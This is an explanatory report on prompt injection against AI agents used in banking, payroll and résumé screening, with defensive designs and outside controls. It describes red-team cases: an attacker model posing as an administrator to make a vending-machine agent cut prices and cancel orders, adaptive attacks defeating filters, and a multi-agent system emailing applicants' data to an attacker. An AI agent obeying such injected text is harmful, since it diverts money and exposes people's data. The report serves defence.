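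GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, setting prices and ordering stock. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an item to $0.50, order something worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red did this without full knowledge of the agent's model or design, so a bank can't rely on keeping those secret.

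### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences using automated search, reinforcement learning and more than 500 human testers. Two of the defences were against jailbreaking, and the table covers the other ten.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
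| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known attacks | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a second model from a secret task | Every case tested |
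| MELON | Repeats the run without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded at rates as low as 1% against the two prompting defences and 2% against Meta SecAlign. On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human testers together succeeded in all of them.

These attackers had advantages that a fraudster may lack. In the search against the classifiers, for example, they could see each classifier's score and try again. Nasr and colleagues defend this on the grounds that security researchers normally assume an attacker knows the system and has ample resources. Testing under that assumption is the right way to find out whether a defence is sound, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary criminal would get through a bank's defences.

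Ma and colleagues tested a weaker attacker, who doesn't know which defence is in use and learns only how often an injection succeeded. This is realistic for theft, because someone who diverts payments can count the money that arrives. The attacker used a language model to improve each injection over six rounds, which raised the success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o mini from zero to 28.0%, and against ProtectAI's classifier from 7.2% to 15.4%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more resistant model, the rate against PIGuard reached only 4.6%.

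Newer models resist much better, but attackers can use newer models too. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Google DeepMind, November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues had 16 AI agents attack each of 100 scenarios. The agents shared notes and had up to 320 attempts between them. The table shows how many scenarios each model survived when Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker, ran the agents.

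| Model under attack | Scenarios survived after 150 attempts | After all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in every scenario when the weaker Flash models ran the attack. It failed in 13% of scenarios only when the attacker was as capable as itself. Better models therefore strengthen both attack and defense, and a bank that keeps an old model falls behind attackers.

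The test makes the models look weaker than they would in a bank, because Google had switched off the defences it normally runs outside the model and the attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task. A model that logs an unwanted health reading might still refuse to send $5,000 to a stranger. But in a payment system, a malicious request to add a payee or pay an invoice also looks harmless, because only the account number is wrong.

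Kurakin and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outside defences on. Their attack broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts per scenario, and a public attack tool broke 2. The attacker and the scenarios differed from those in the main test, so the outside defences may not be the only reason for the lower rate.

### How far to rely on them

The case for these defences is that most attackers are less capable than Google DeepMind. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model failed at least sometimes, but only about 3% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kurakin and colleagues write that attacks from this competition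 now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Most of the injections that Google found on the open web were cruder than those in the competition.

Filters also help a little against better attackers. The attack by Ma and colleagues succeeded 52.4% of the time against GPT-4o mini with no defence and 28.0% of the time with the PIGuard filter. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth using as one limited part of a defence, because they are easy to install and block unsophisticated attempts.

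Halving the success rate helps more when the attacker gets few attempts. An applicant usually sends an employer one résumé, so halving the rate roughly halves the number of successful attacks. A fraudster who can keep sending one-cent transfers needs only about twice as many to get the same result, which costs a few cents more. If one success moves a large payment or exposes a payroll file, the filter has probably only delayed the loss.

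The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view. David C advises buyers to beware of sellers who claim their product can "stop" prompt injection and to prefer those who can explain how theirs reduces the risk. He is also wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. In interim advice published in August 2026, the centre told organisations not to rely solely on built-in safeguards, according to SC Magazine UK. The advice followed several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised, and formal guidance will replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

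Model developers say much the same, even though they would profit from announcing a cure. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI write that robustness "remains far from solved". Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that defences should not depend on strengthening the model alone. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that companies building agents now think a full solution inside the model is unlikely.

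### Where a filter is still worth having

Filters are most reliable when they check for something exact. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, in which an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from the model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it was the only defence that held, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. A bank could use such a check to block answers containing another customer's account number or a link to an outside site. The check would be much less useful against a misleading sentence, which contains no fixed string to search for.

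Filters that judge meaning are still useful for sorting text if a false alarm does little harm to an honest person. The table lists a suggested action for each filter to take when it flags text.

| Text that the filter flags | What should happen | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Payment reference | The assistant answers without it, and the app shows it as plain text in the list of payments | The customer reads it herself |
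| Invoice or loan document | The application holds any payment or approval that depends on it, and an employee checks the document | A delay |
| Résumé | The screener scores only the visible text, and a recruiter sees the flagged passage | A minute of the recruiter's time |
| Help-desk ticket | The assistant loses the tools that change records, and a clerk deals with the ticket | The clerk does the work by hand |
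| Customer's chat message | The assistant declines that request and offers a member of staff | The customer rephrases or waits |

The filter has to run before the action. *FinHarness* (2026), which tests safety checks for financial agents, compares checks made before and after a tool runs. When an action can't be reversed, such as a bank transfer or a rejection email that has already reached an applicant, a check made after the tool runs may improve the measured results but still come too late to prevent the harm.

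The application shouldn't reveal the filter's score or the words that triggered it, since that would help an attacker refine the next attempt. Hiding them gives limited protection, because Ma and colleagues' attacker never saw a score. The bank should record every flag along with the account or sender behind the text. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal one early. A run of similar flagged references from one account would be a comparable warning.

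Text that passes the filter should get no extra trust. An assistant that is too dangerous to run without the filter is also too dangerous to run with one that a patient attacker can get past.

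## How can an application be designed so that an injection does little harm?

A developer who can't stop a model from following injected text can still limit what the model controls. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action that damages the system or its surroundings. The principle also applies to the agent's replies, which can leak data through a link or mislead another program that reads them.

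A bank's assistant should be designed so that text in a payment reference cannot start a payment, choose who receives it or show the customer a link. This approach assumes that some injections will fool the model. Because the protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement, it doesn't weaken when attackers find better wording.

These protections make an application less general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that an agent meant to do anything a user asks can offer reliable safety guarantees with current models, and they recommend building agents for one application. This limit matters less to a bank or an HR department than to the maker of a general assistant, because customers and employees tend to ask for the same few things.

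### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to apply the principle. Each leaves an attacker some influence, which the last column shows.

| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get the wrong item chosen, if the text is in the request itself |
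| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads outside text, and can make only those calls | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and another step combines the answers | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads outside text, which goes to a quarantined model with no tools | Falsify what the quarantined model returns |
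| Code then execute | The privileged model writes a whole program, which calls the tools and the quarantined models | Falsify values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Affect the query, but not the wording of the reply |

Their customer-service example is a furniture shop's chatbot. It answers from the shop's own documents, so the main danger is the customer's message. A customer might try to make the bot insult the shop so they can post a screenshot, or might paste in malicious text from someone else.

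The shop could add a classifier that refuses questions about anything but furniture, but it would give one verdict on the whole message, so an attacker could put a question about sofas next to the real request. An action selector is stricter because it compares the message with a list of approved requests and carries out the closest one, or refuses if none is close enough. Odd wording may still select the wrong request, but the shop has made sure that every request on the list is safe.

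A bank could build much of its chat assistant this way, with items for showing a balance, blocking a card and opening the page for changing an address. The assistant couldn't handle requests that its developers didn't anticipate. If the bank wants the model to write the replies, it can add context minimisation, which removes the customer's message before the model sees the account data.

Fixing the plan before the assistant reads untrusted data allows more varied work. Suppose a manager asks an HR assistant to email today's interview schedule to a colleague. The assistant plans to read the calendar and then send one email to that colleague. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a recipient or open a personnel file, but it can change what the email says.

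### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a quick test that a team can apply to any of these designs. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should start a new session with an empty context or work under a person's supervision. The rule resembles Willison's conditions for data theft, but it also covers actions that send no data anywhere. The payroll assistant has all three properties because it reads tickets, opens employee records and changes salary accounts.

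An agent can also change its properties partway through a task. In Meta's example, an agent searches the web and then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

The rule is too lenient for some banking and HR applications. A bank assistant that can't send or change anything satisfies it, and so does a résumé screener with no access to other private data, although planted text can mislead both. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address false information in an agent's reply, which it considers less serious. That judgment seems wrong for a bank's own app, because a message like Blue41's could get a customer's login stolen.

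### How CaMeL tracks each value

CaMeL is a Google DeepMind system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns and adds a record of where every value came from. If a customer asks it to pay the bill in a certain file, it works like this:

1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the file. It writes a short Python program that opens the file, asks for the amount and the account number, and makes the payment.
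2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It sends the file's text to the quarantined model, which returns the two values.
3. The interpreter labels both values as coming from the file and keeps the labels attached to anything calculated from them.
4. Before the payment, a policy written as a Python function inspects the labels. It allows or refuses the call and gives a reason.

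An instruction in the bill to change the customer's password has no effect, because the program contains no such step. A false account number still reaches the payment tool, so the policy has to block it, perhaps by requiring that account numbers come from the customer or her saved payees.

But the account number on a genuine bill also comes from the file, so the policy blocks that payment too. The label shows only who could have written a value, so the policy can't use it to tell whether the value is correct. The bank can either ask the customer to confirm the payment or accept account numbers from files and lose the protection.

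A list of approved payees avoids some of these refusals. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses an attack from AgentDojo's banking tests in which a bill includes an instruction to pay the attacker as well. An approved list stops that payment if the attacker isn't on it, but it doesn't stop an injection that makes the agent pay a listed company twice. CaMeL's policies check each call separately, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) tries to improve on this by adding rules about sequences of calls. A rule that allows only one payment per bill could catch the duplicate.

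*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes gaps in CaMeL's tracking. If a program sends an email only when a balance is above some figure, anyone who sees whether the email arrived learns something about the balance. CaMeL blocks the plain version of this leak, but a program can hide it by changing a variable in a step that runs only sometimes, because CaMeL doesn't relabel the variable when the program skips that step. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop that the labels don't cover, which could release a secret one bit at a time. These gaps matter to anyone relying on a formal guarantee, though fraudsters would probably find it much easier to use a false invoice.

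### What the protection costs

CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within the scope of the design succeeded. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* gives these figures in a comparison of similar systems. Later tests by other researchers found a much larger drop in completed tasks when CaMeL's policies were turned on.

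| Test without attacks | CaMeL without policies | CaMeL with policies |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's banking tasks, two models | 32 and 34 of 48 runs completed | 18 of 48 for both |
| AgentDojo's team-chat tasks, four models | 13 to 17 of 21 tasks completed | 4 to 6 of 21 |

The banking results come from Garby and colleagues, and the team-chat results come from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), which used 2026 models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.4. Better models therefore don't remove the drawback, because a policy blocks the same steps regardless of the model.

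*SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL on all of AgentDojo through an adapter. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a competing design that lets the agent choose each step as it goes, completed 59 tasks and let 4 attacks through. Its developers ran the comparison, and the adapter may have caused CaMeL to fail some tasks, but CaMeL's low score is consistent with the other two tests.

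Garby and colleagues also found that planning before reading generally stops attacks that need a tool call the customer's task would never include, even without labels or policies. This describes 97 of the banking suite's 144 pairings of task and attack. For example, an attacker who wants money needs a payment call, which a request for a spending summary would never include.

In their reruns, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded against CaMeL without policies and none of 588 succeeded with them, but the policies halved the number of completed tasks. These figures understate the value of the policies, because AgentDojo's injections weren't written with CaMeL in mind. An attacker who knew the design would leave the plan alone and change the account number in a payment that the customer had already asked for, which only a policy can stop.

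Two of the five successful attacks came from a request to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The model wrote a program that carried out whatever instructions the file contained, so the attacker could again choose which tools to use. Planning protects a user only if the model can decide which actions to take from her request alone.

Garby and colleagues built their own agent, Randori, which lets the model declare in its program, before any outside text can influence it, that it will trust a particular outside value. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of the 48 banking runs. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on a task in which the customer asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file and the attacker had replaced the file. When the model was not allowed to trust outside values, the agent blocked this attack but completed fewer tasks. CaMeL's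 developers had encountered the same case and excluded it from their system's scope. Labels cannot resolve it, because the customer did ask the agent to follow the file.

The extra models also cost money. CaMeL uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens as an ordinary agent. Checking actions without splitting the model is cheaper. *Kairos* (2026) settles most cases with fixed rules and uses a model only for the rest, which added 17.7% to the tokens used on ordinary tasks. For a bank, tripling the cost of a short answer may matter less than leaving some customers without an answer.

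### What has followed CaMeL

Many companies now divide work among several agents, which can undo CaMeL's protection. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coordinating agent used one agent to query a database and another to send messages. All three ran CaMeL without extra policies. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details, and the database contained an injected request to email the details to an outside address.

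The database agent and the coordinator treated the injected text as data. But the coordinator then put the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent, which treats whatever the coordinator sends as a user's request. Although each agent followed its own rules, the messaging agent planned the extra email and sent the applicants' details to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving each agent two inputs, one for instructions and one for data that its planning model can't see. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the two inputs. Models differed widely. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without this protection, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed.

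On a separate set of professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent cut the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The two inputs lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average.

*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes FIDES, an experimental part of Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. FIDES gives each piece of content one label for whether the company trusts it and another for who may see it. Before a tool runs, ordinary code checks the labels of everything the agent has read so far against the tool's rules. By default, a quarantined model reads the untrusted text, and the main model gets only a reference to it.

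Microsoft's later post *Information-flow control* shows how labels can limit who receives an answer. In its example, an agent answers email for an employee called Alex. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the sales figures, and Marco, who isn't entitled to see them, has asked about sales. Once the agent has read both messages, it can reply without approval only to someone who was allowed to read both. Marco wasn't, so the agent has to check with Alex before replying to him. The same rule could keep one employee's salary out of a reply to another employee's help-desk ticket. Microsoft also argues that such rules reduce the number of approvals people have to give, so they should pay more attention to those that remain.

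FIDES has a serious weakness in its default settings. If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats the tool's data as trusted and public. A bank that connected a new source of customer messages and forgot to label it would lose the protection without warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse this default, and it should for applications that handle money. The labels can also be too strict, because one untrusted message makes everything after it in the session untrusted.

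According to UMass's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Google Cloud's platform for business agents compares each proposed tool call with the user's intent and with rules written in plain language. A company can write such rules more easily than code, but software that has to interpret intent probably gives an attacker more ways to get a harmful action approved than a fixed rule about labels does.

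Looser designs give up the guarantee to keep the agent more useful. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one agent explores the untrusted material and passes short hints to another agent that acts. Shortening the hints makes the system more secure but less useful. The developers say that a stronger attack might defeat this design.

Strict designs do worst on open-ended work. *AgentDyn* (2026), a set of tests in which outside text often contains instructions that the agent should follow, found that nearly all the defences with excellent scores on older tests struggled. Ma and colleagues note that no attack in these tests succeeded against CaMeL with any model, but that it also completed none of the tasks.

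Attackers who adapt might also find weaknesses in these systems. *Adaptive Evaluation* points out that most of the systems' published results come from fixed attacks, which had made filters and model training look more effective than they were. In the paper's own small trial, Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about what the task needs, cut successful attacks on a weak model from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written to get around Progent succeeded no more often.

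### Redesigning the answer to "What are my recent transactions?"

This redesign starts from a remedy that Blue41 discussed with its client, keeping payment descriptions out of the context unless a question needs them. The assistant could handle the request like this:

1. The model reads the customer's question and chooses "list transactions" from a fixed menu, with a start date and an end date.
2. Ordinary code fetches the records with the customer's own permissions.
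3. The code passes the model only the fields in the table below, and the model writes a short summary.
4. The app prints the summary as plain text, with the full list of transactions underneath.

| Field | What the model receives | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and date | The amount and date | The same |
| Company in the bank's own directory | The directory's name for it | The same name |
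| Unknown sender | A placeholder such as "Sender A" | The sender's name as plain text |
| Payment reference | Nothing | The reference as plain text, marked as the sender's words |

The verified names have to come from the bank's directory, because a merchant can choose its own trading name and could put an instruction in it.

The app also limits what the reply can contain. It encodes the model's text, and it doesn't turn web addresses into links or load images. If the customer needs another page, the model picks it from a list and the app displays a button for it. Encoding alone would have stopped Positive Security's attack, even if the model had repeated the attacker's text in full.

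The fake login request in Blue41's test would now appear only in the list, as a stranger's note next to a two-cent payment. Some customers might still believe it, but the assistant would no longer present it as the bank's own message or add details of their real payments.

Customers would notice a few limits. If someone asks which payments mention "holiday", code can search the references for the word without showing them to the model. It is harder to find the payments for a ski trip if the reference says "chalet". To handle such questions, an isolated model could read one reference at a time and choose from a fixed list of categories, such as rent, travel or salary. An attacker's text could then cause a wrong category only for the payment that carries it.

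The likely remaining damage is a wrong label. An injection in a payment reference could get a friend's transfer filed under "salary", which hardly matters in a spending chart but would matter a lot if the bank later used the same categories to decide how much the customer could borrow. The bank should therefore treat a category as a guess about text an outsider wrote, even after saving it in its own records.

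The design also fails if someone gives a field the wrong trust label, for example by adding the senders' names to the directory without checking them. A customer can bring in untrusted text by pasting a message from a fraudster into the chat. The redesign protects only this assistant. Positive Security's bank advertises other AI agents that continuously analyse transactions, which may still read every reference.

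### Redesigning the résumé screener

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare several designs for a résumé screener. The simplest puts all the résumés into one context and asks for a ranking. It copes with a few dozen résumés at most, and any one of them can affect how the model treats the others. In the best design for ranking, an isolated model turns each résumé into a fixed format and a later step compares the results. An employer could build it like this:

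1. The application extracts the text from a picture of each page, which leaves out hidden words.
2. An isolated model reads one résumé. It has no tools and sees no other applicant. It fills in a form with a number of years, a level of degree from a list, and yes or no for each skill, and it gives the line of the résumé that supports each answer.
3. Code rejects any answer that isn't one of the permitted values.
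4. Code applies the employer's scoring rule and sorts the applicants.
5. The recruiter sees the score next to the supporting lines.

Suppose the rule gives one point for each year of experience up to ten, three points for a relevant degree and two for each of four skills, for a maximum of 21. An honest applicant with two years' experience, no degree and one of the skills gets 4. The table shows what the same person could gain by planting text.

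| Planted text | Score | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Skills in white text | 4 | The text never reaches the model |
| A notice that the employer has relaxed its rules | 4, unless the model misreads a field | The rule is in the code, which doesn't read the notice |
| A visible order to give top marks | 4 if the model ignores it, up to 21 if it obeys | The supporting lines contain no such experience |
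| A visible, invented job with eight more years and the other three skills | 18 | Nothing in the software |

The false notice worked best in most of Mu and colleagues' tests, where the model judged whether an applicant met the requirements. It can do little here, because code adds up the points and can't waive a requirement. Roy and colleagues also kept résumés separate from the screening rules, but their models still had to apply the rules, and some continued to follow instructions in the résumé.

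An injected instruction can still succeed with the isolated model, which is no harder to fool than any other, but the design limits the gain to that applicant's own score. In Wirth's experiment, planted text made the model portray rival applicants badly, which this design prevents.

The invented job gets through because the system works as intended. The model copies the false statement from the résumé into the form, and the code awards the points. As with any data injection, separating instructions from data doesn't detect the lie. The employer has to check the claim outside the résumé, with a work test, a reference or an interview. Applicants lied to recruiters long before AI screening, and the redesign doesn't solve that problem.

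Recruiters also like to read summaries, but having a model write them from résumés would expose it to applicants' text again. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having the privileged model write a template before anyone opens a résumé, such as a sentence saying that one applicant has a certain number of years more experience than another. Code then fills in the names and calculates the difference. The summaries are dull, but applicants can't insert their own sentences into them.

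A fixed form loses information. It may have no field for management experience gained as a volunteer, or for several years spent caring for a parent. The employer can reduce the harm by showing recruiters the whole résumé of every applicant near the cut-off. A fixed form also requires the employer to decide in advance what it is looking for, which takes effort but makes a score easier to explain than a model's overall impression.

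### Which flexibility is worth giving up

Choosing the tools before reading outside text is a sensible default for any assistant that can take actions. It has little downside when the user has stated the task clearly, and in Garby and colleagues' analysis it was enough to defeat about two-thirds of the banking attacks. For questions about transactions, also withholding the references from the model makes the assistant only slightly less useful, because the app can still display them.

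Refusing every value that comes from outside is much less convenient, because customers upload invoices to avoid typing the account number. The refusal is still worth it for a payment the bank can't reverse, since losing a minute to a wrong refusal is better than possibly losing the money to a wrong payment. Applying the same policy to filing invoices by date would be a nuisance with almost no benefit.

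None of these designs works well for requests that let outside text determine the agent's actions, such as "deal with everything in my inbox". An employer can instead have an isolated model sort the messages and an employee pick the action for each group. If that saves too little time to be useful, the task isn't yet suitable for an agent with access to payroll.

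## Which controls outside the model protect payments, payroll and personal data?

Even a well-designed assistant sometimes has to act on a value that an outsider wrote, such as the account number on an invoice. Software and people outside the model then control whether money moves. They check the requested action, not the text that led to it.

### Giving each agent its own identity

In the payroll attack described earlier, the assistant used the clerk's permissions, and the log named the clerk. Both problems disappear if the agent has its own account. The payroll system can then require every action to be in three sets at once:

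permitted actions = what the user may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the task needs

Suppose a clerk may read payslips and change bank accounts, while the agent may only read payslips and draft replies. When the clerk uses the agent on a ticket about an employee's payslip, the agent can read that payslip and draft a reply. An injected instruction to change a bank account fails, although the clerk could make the change herself.

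The agent also needs a credential, which is the digital proof that it may act. A safe arrangement works like this:

1. The clerk opens a ticket, and the application asks the company's login server for a credential for that ticket.
2. The server issues a token, a signed piece of data that names the clerk, the agent, the permitted actions and an expiry time a few minutes away.
3. The application's code attaches the token to each tool call. The model never receives the token, so injected text can't make the model reveal it.
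4. The payroll system checks the token and records both the clerk and the agent.

A short expiry time on a login session helps only if renewing the session requires fresh proof of identity. Microsoft's *Investigating Storm-2755* describes criminals who stole login sessions from Canadian employees to divert their salaries. They kept the sessions active by signing in automatically about every 30 minutes, and the sessions they didn't maintain stopped working after around 30 days.

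Standards for AI agents' identities are at an early stage. NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), to ask for views on a possible project. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November talk on the feedback and next steps. For now, companies have to adapt the login systems they already use for staff.

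### What Meta's support system failed to check

A login system also has to deal with people who have lost their logins. Meta gave part of that job to a support assistant, which attackers used to seize Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security describes a video in which the attackers first used a VPN, which can disguise a user's location, to appear to be near the owner's home town. They then told the assistant to add their email address, and it sent a one-time code there that let them reset the password.

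The code proved only that the attackers could read their own email. If Meta had sent it to an address the owner had registered earlier, entering the correct code would have been evidence that the requester was the owner.

According to *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026), Meta notified at least 20,225 people. The takeovers began around 17 April, about six weeks before the method spread widely on Telegram. They gave the attackers access to private messages, contact details and dates of birth.

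In its breach notice, Meta wrote that the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path", which failed to check that the email address matched the one on the account. Blaming ordinary software instead of the AI suits Meta, but the explanation is consistent with the attack, which needed no clever wording.

If Meta is right, an identity check needs to be in code, and someone also has to test that code. A single test request with an unregistered address should have exposed the bug.

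Reports disagree about whether two-factor authentication protected accounts. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites researchers who thought it didn't. Krebs reports that the attackers found their method failed against accounts with multi-factor authentication, and Whittaker also says the flaw affected only accounts without it. That version is more convincing because the attackers had no obvious reason to understate what they could do.

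Engadget also reports that the assistant relied on the account holder's physical location, which the VPN faked. A bank can reasonably treat an unfamiliar location as a warning, but it shouldn't accept a familiar one as proof of identity.

Meta disabled the chatbot and removed the code that let it reset accounts. A bank's assistant could still help a locked-out customer by opening the recovery page. Code behind that page would send the confirmation to the phone number already on file. A customer who no longer has that phone would have to prove her identity another way, perhaps in a branch.

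### Tying an approval to the amount and the payee

European payment rules already include a control that works well against a steered assistant. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the details of strong customer authentication, the EU's name for multi-factor authentication. For online payments it adds "dynamic linking", which has three main requirements:

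- The customer must be able to see the amount and the payee.
- The approval code must be specific to that amount and that payee.
- Any change to either one must make the code invalid.

The rules don't prescribe a technology. In one possible method, the customer's phone and the bank share a secret key *k*, and the phone calculates

code = MAC(*k*, amount, payee, transaction number)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a function whose result nobody can feasibly compute without the key. The bank repeats the calculation for the payment it is about to make and refuses it if the result differs from the original.

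Suppose a customer uploads an electricity bill for €180, and hidden text in it contains an attacker's account number. If the assistant switched the payment to the attacker's account after she approved it, the code would no longer match and the payment would fail. If the assistant made the switch before she approved it, the code would match, but her phone would show the attacker as the payee, so she would have to read the screen to catch the change.

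This protection works only if the bank's payment system, not the model, supplies the details on the approval screen. Otherwise, an injection could make the screen show the electricity company while the money went elsewhere. The rules require banks to protect the authenticity of what the customer sees, and to add extra separation when one phone both starts and approves the payment, because a compromised phone could undermine both steps.

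People rarely recognise an account number, so checking the payee's name also helps. Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer a check that compares the payee's name with the name on the account, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). If the assistant entered the electricity company's name with the attacker's account number, the check should reveal the mismatch. It wouldn't help if the attacker had opened an account in a very similar name.

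Banks don't have to ask for a code every time. The table lists exemptions that an injected assistant might exploit.

| Payment that may go through without a new code | What an injected assistant could do |
|---|---|
| Up to €30 online, within a limit of €100 in total or five payments in a row | Send an attacker several small payments |
| To a payee on the customer's trusted list | Pay a listed company twice or pay it too much |
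| Between the customer's own accounts at the same bank | Move savings to an account that is easier to spend from |
| One that the bank's risk analysis rates as low risk | Make a payment that resembles the customer's usual spending |
| Through an approved system for business customers | Whatever that system's own checks allow |

The customer must authenticate to add someone to the trusted list. An attacker who gets her to approve that one change could then receive larger payments without further codes, so the bank should explain the consequence clearly on the approval screen.

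The European Commission lets banks ask for a code even when an exemption applies. A bank could therefore turn off the exemptions for payments that its assistant prepares. Customers would have to approve a few more small payments, but they could still use the exemptions when they paid without the assistant.

These rules do much less for personal data. After a customer has authenticated once, a bank may show her balance and recent transactions for a period without asking her to authenticate again. An injected assistant could read them in that time, so the application has to protect the data with narrow permissions and limits on what can leave it.

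### Confirming a change of salary account

An employer can apply dynamic linking to salary accounts as well. Each approval would cover one employee, one new account number and one start date, and changing any of these would cancel the approval.

The bank's approval code comes too late to protect an employee from a payroll assistant hijacked by prompt injection. Employers usually pay salaries in a batch, and the European Banking Authority's *Dynamic Linking for batch payments* confirms that the code must cover every payee's account number, so adding, removing or changing a number invalidates the code. But the hijacked assistant would change the employee's record days or weeks earlier, so the batch would already contain the attacker's account number when the payroll manager approved it.

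The manager probably wouldn't notice one changed account in a large payroll batch. The submitter of another question to the European Banking Authority argued that making a payer aware of every payee in a large batch is impractical. The employer could instead show her only the accounts that have changed since the last payday. If 14 of 2,000 employees had changed accounts, she could check that each of those 14 had confirmed the change.

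The confirmation must use a channel the attacker doesn't control. In Microsoft's Canadian investigation, the attackers emailed HR from employees' real mailboxes under the subject "Question about direct deposit". They set up rules that hid any email containing "direct deposit" or "bank", so the employees never saw HR's replies. In one case, HR replied with instructions for changing the account. The attackers then logged in to Workday as the employee and redirected a salary payment.

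Microsoft found similar tactics in a 2025 campaign against US universities. The attackers deleted Workday's emails warning employees that their payment details had changed. They also registered their own phones to approve logins to the victims' accounts. If an employer sent its confirmation request to one of those phones, the attacker could approve it.

Calling the employee on a number that has been on file for some time is a safer way to confirm new bank details. Washington's Office of Financial Management tells state payroll offices to call the employee before they enter the new details. They should also ask something that isn't sensitive but is easy to check, such as when the employee last took leave. That question is weaker if the company's HR assistant can look up leave, because an attacker might get the answer from the assistant.

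The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center also recommends using a second channel to verify changes to account details. IC3's *Business Email Compromise The $26 Billion Scam* reports 1,053 complaints about diverted salaries between January 2018 and June 2019, with losses averaging $7,904. People seldom change banks, so a few minutes on the phone to confirm each change seems a small burden. If the employee doesn't answer, the employer can keep paying into the old account.

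The call also exposes data injection, such as a false ticket about a closed bank account, because the real employee will deny having sent it.

### What a person needs to see before approving

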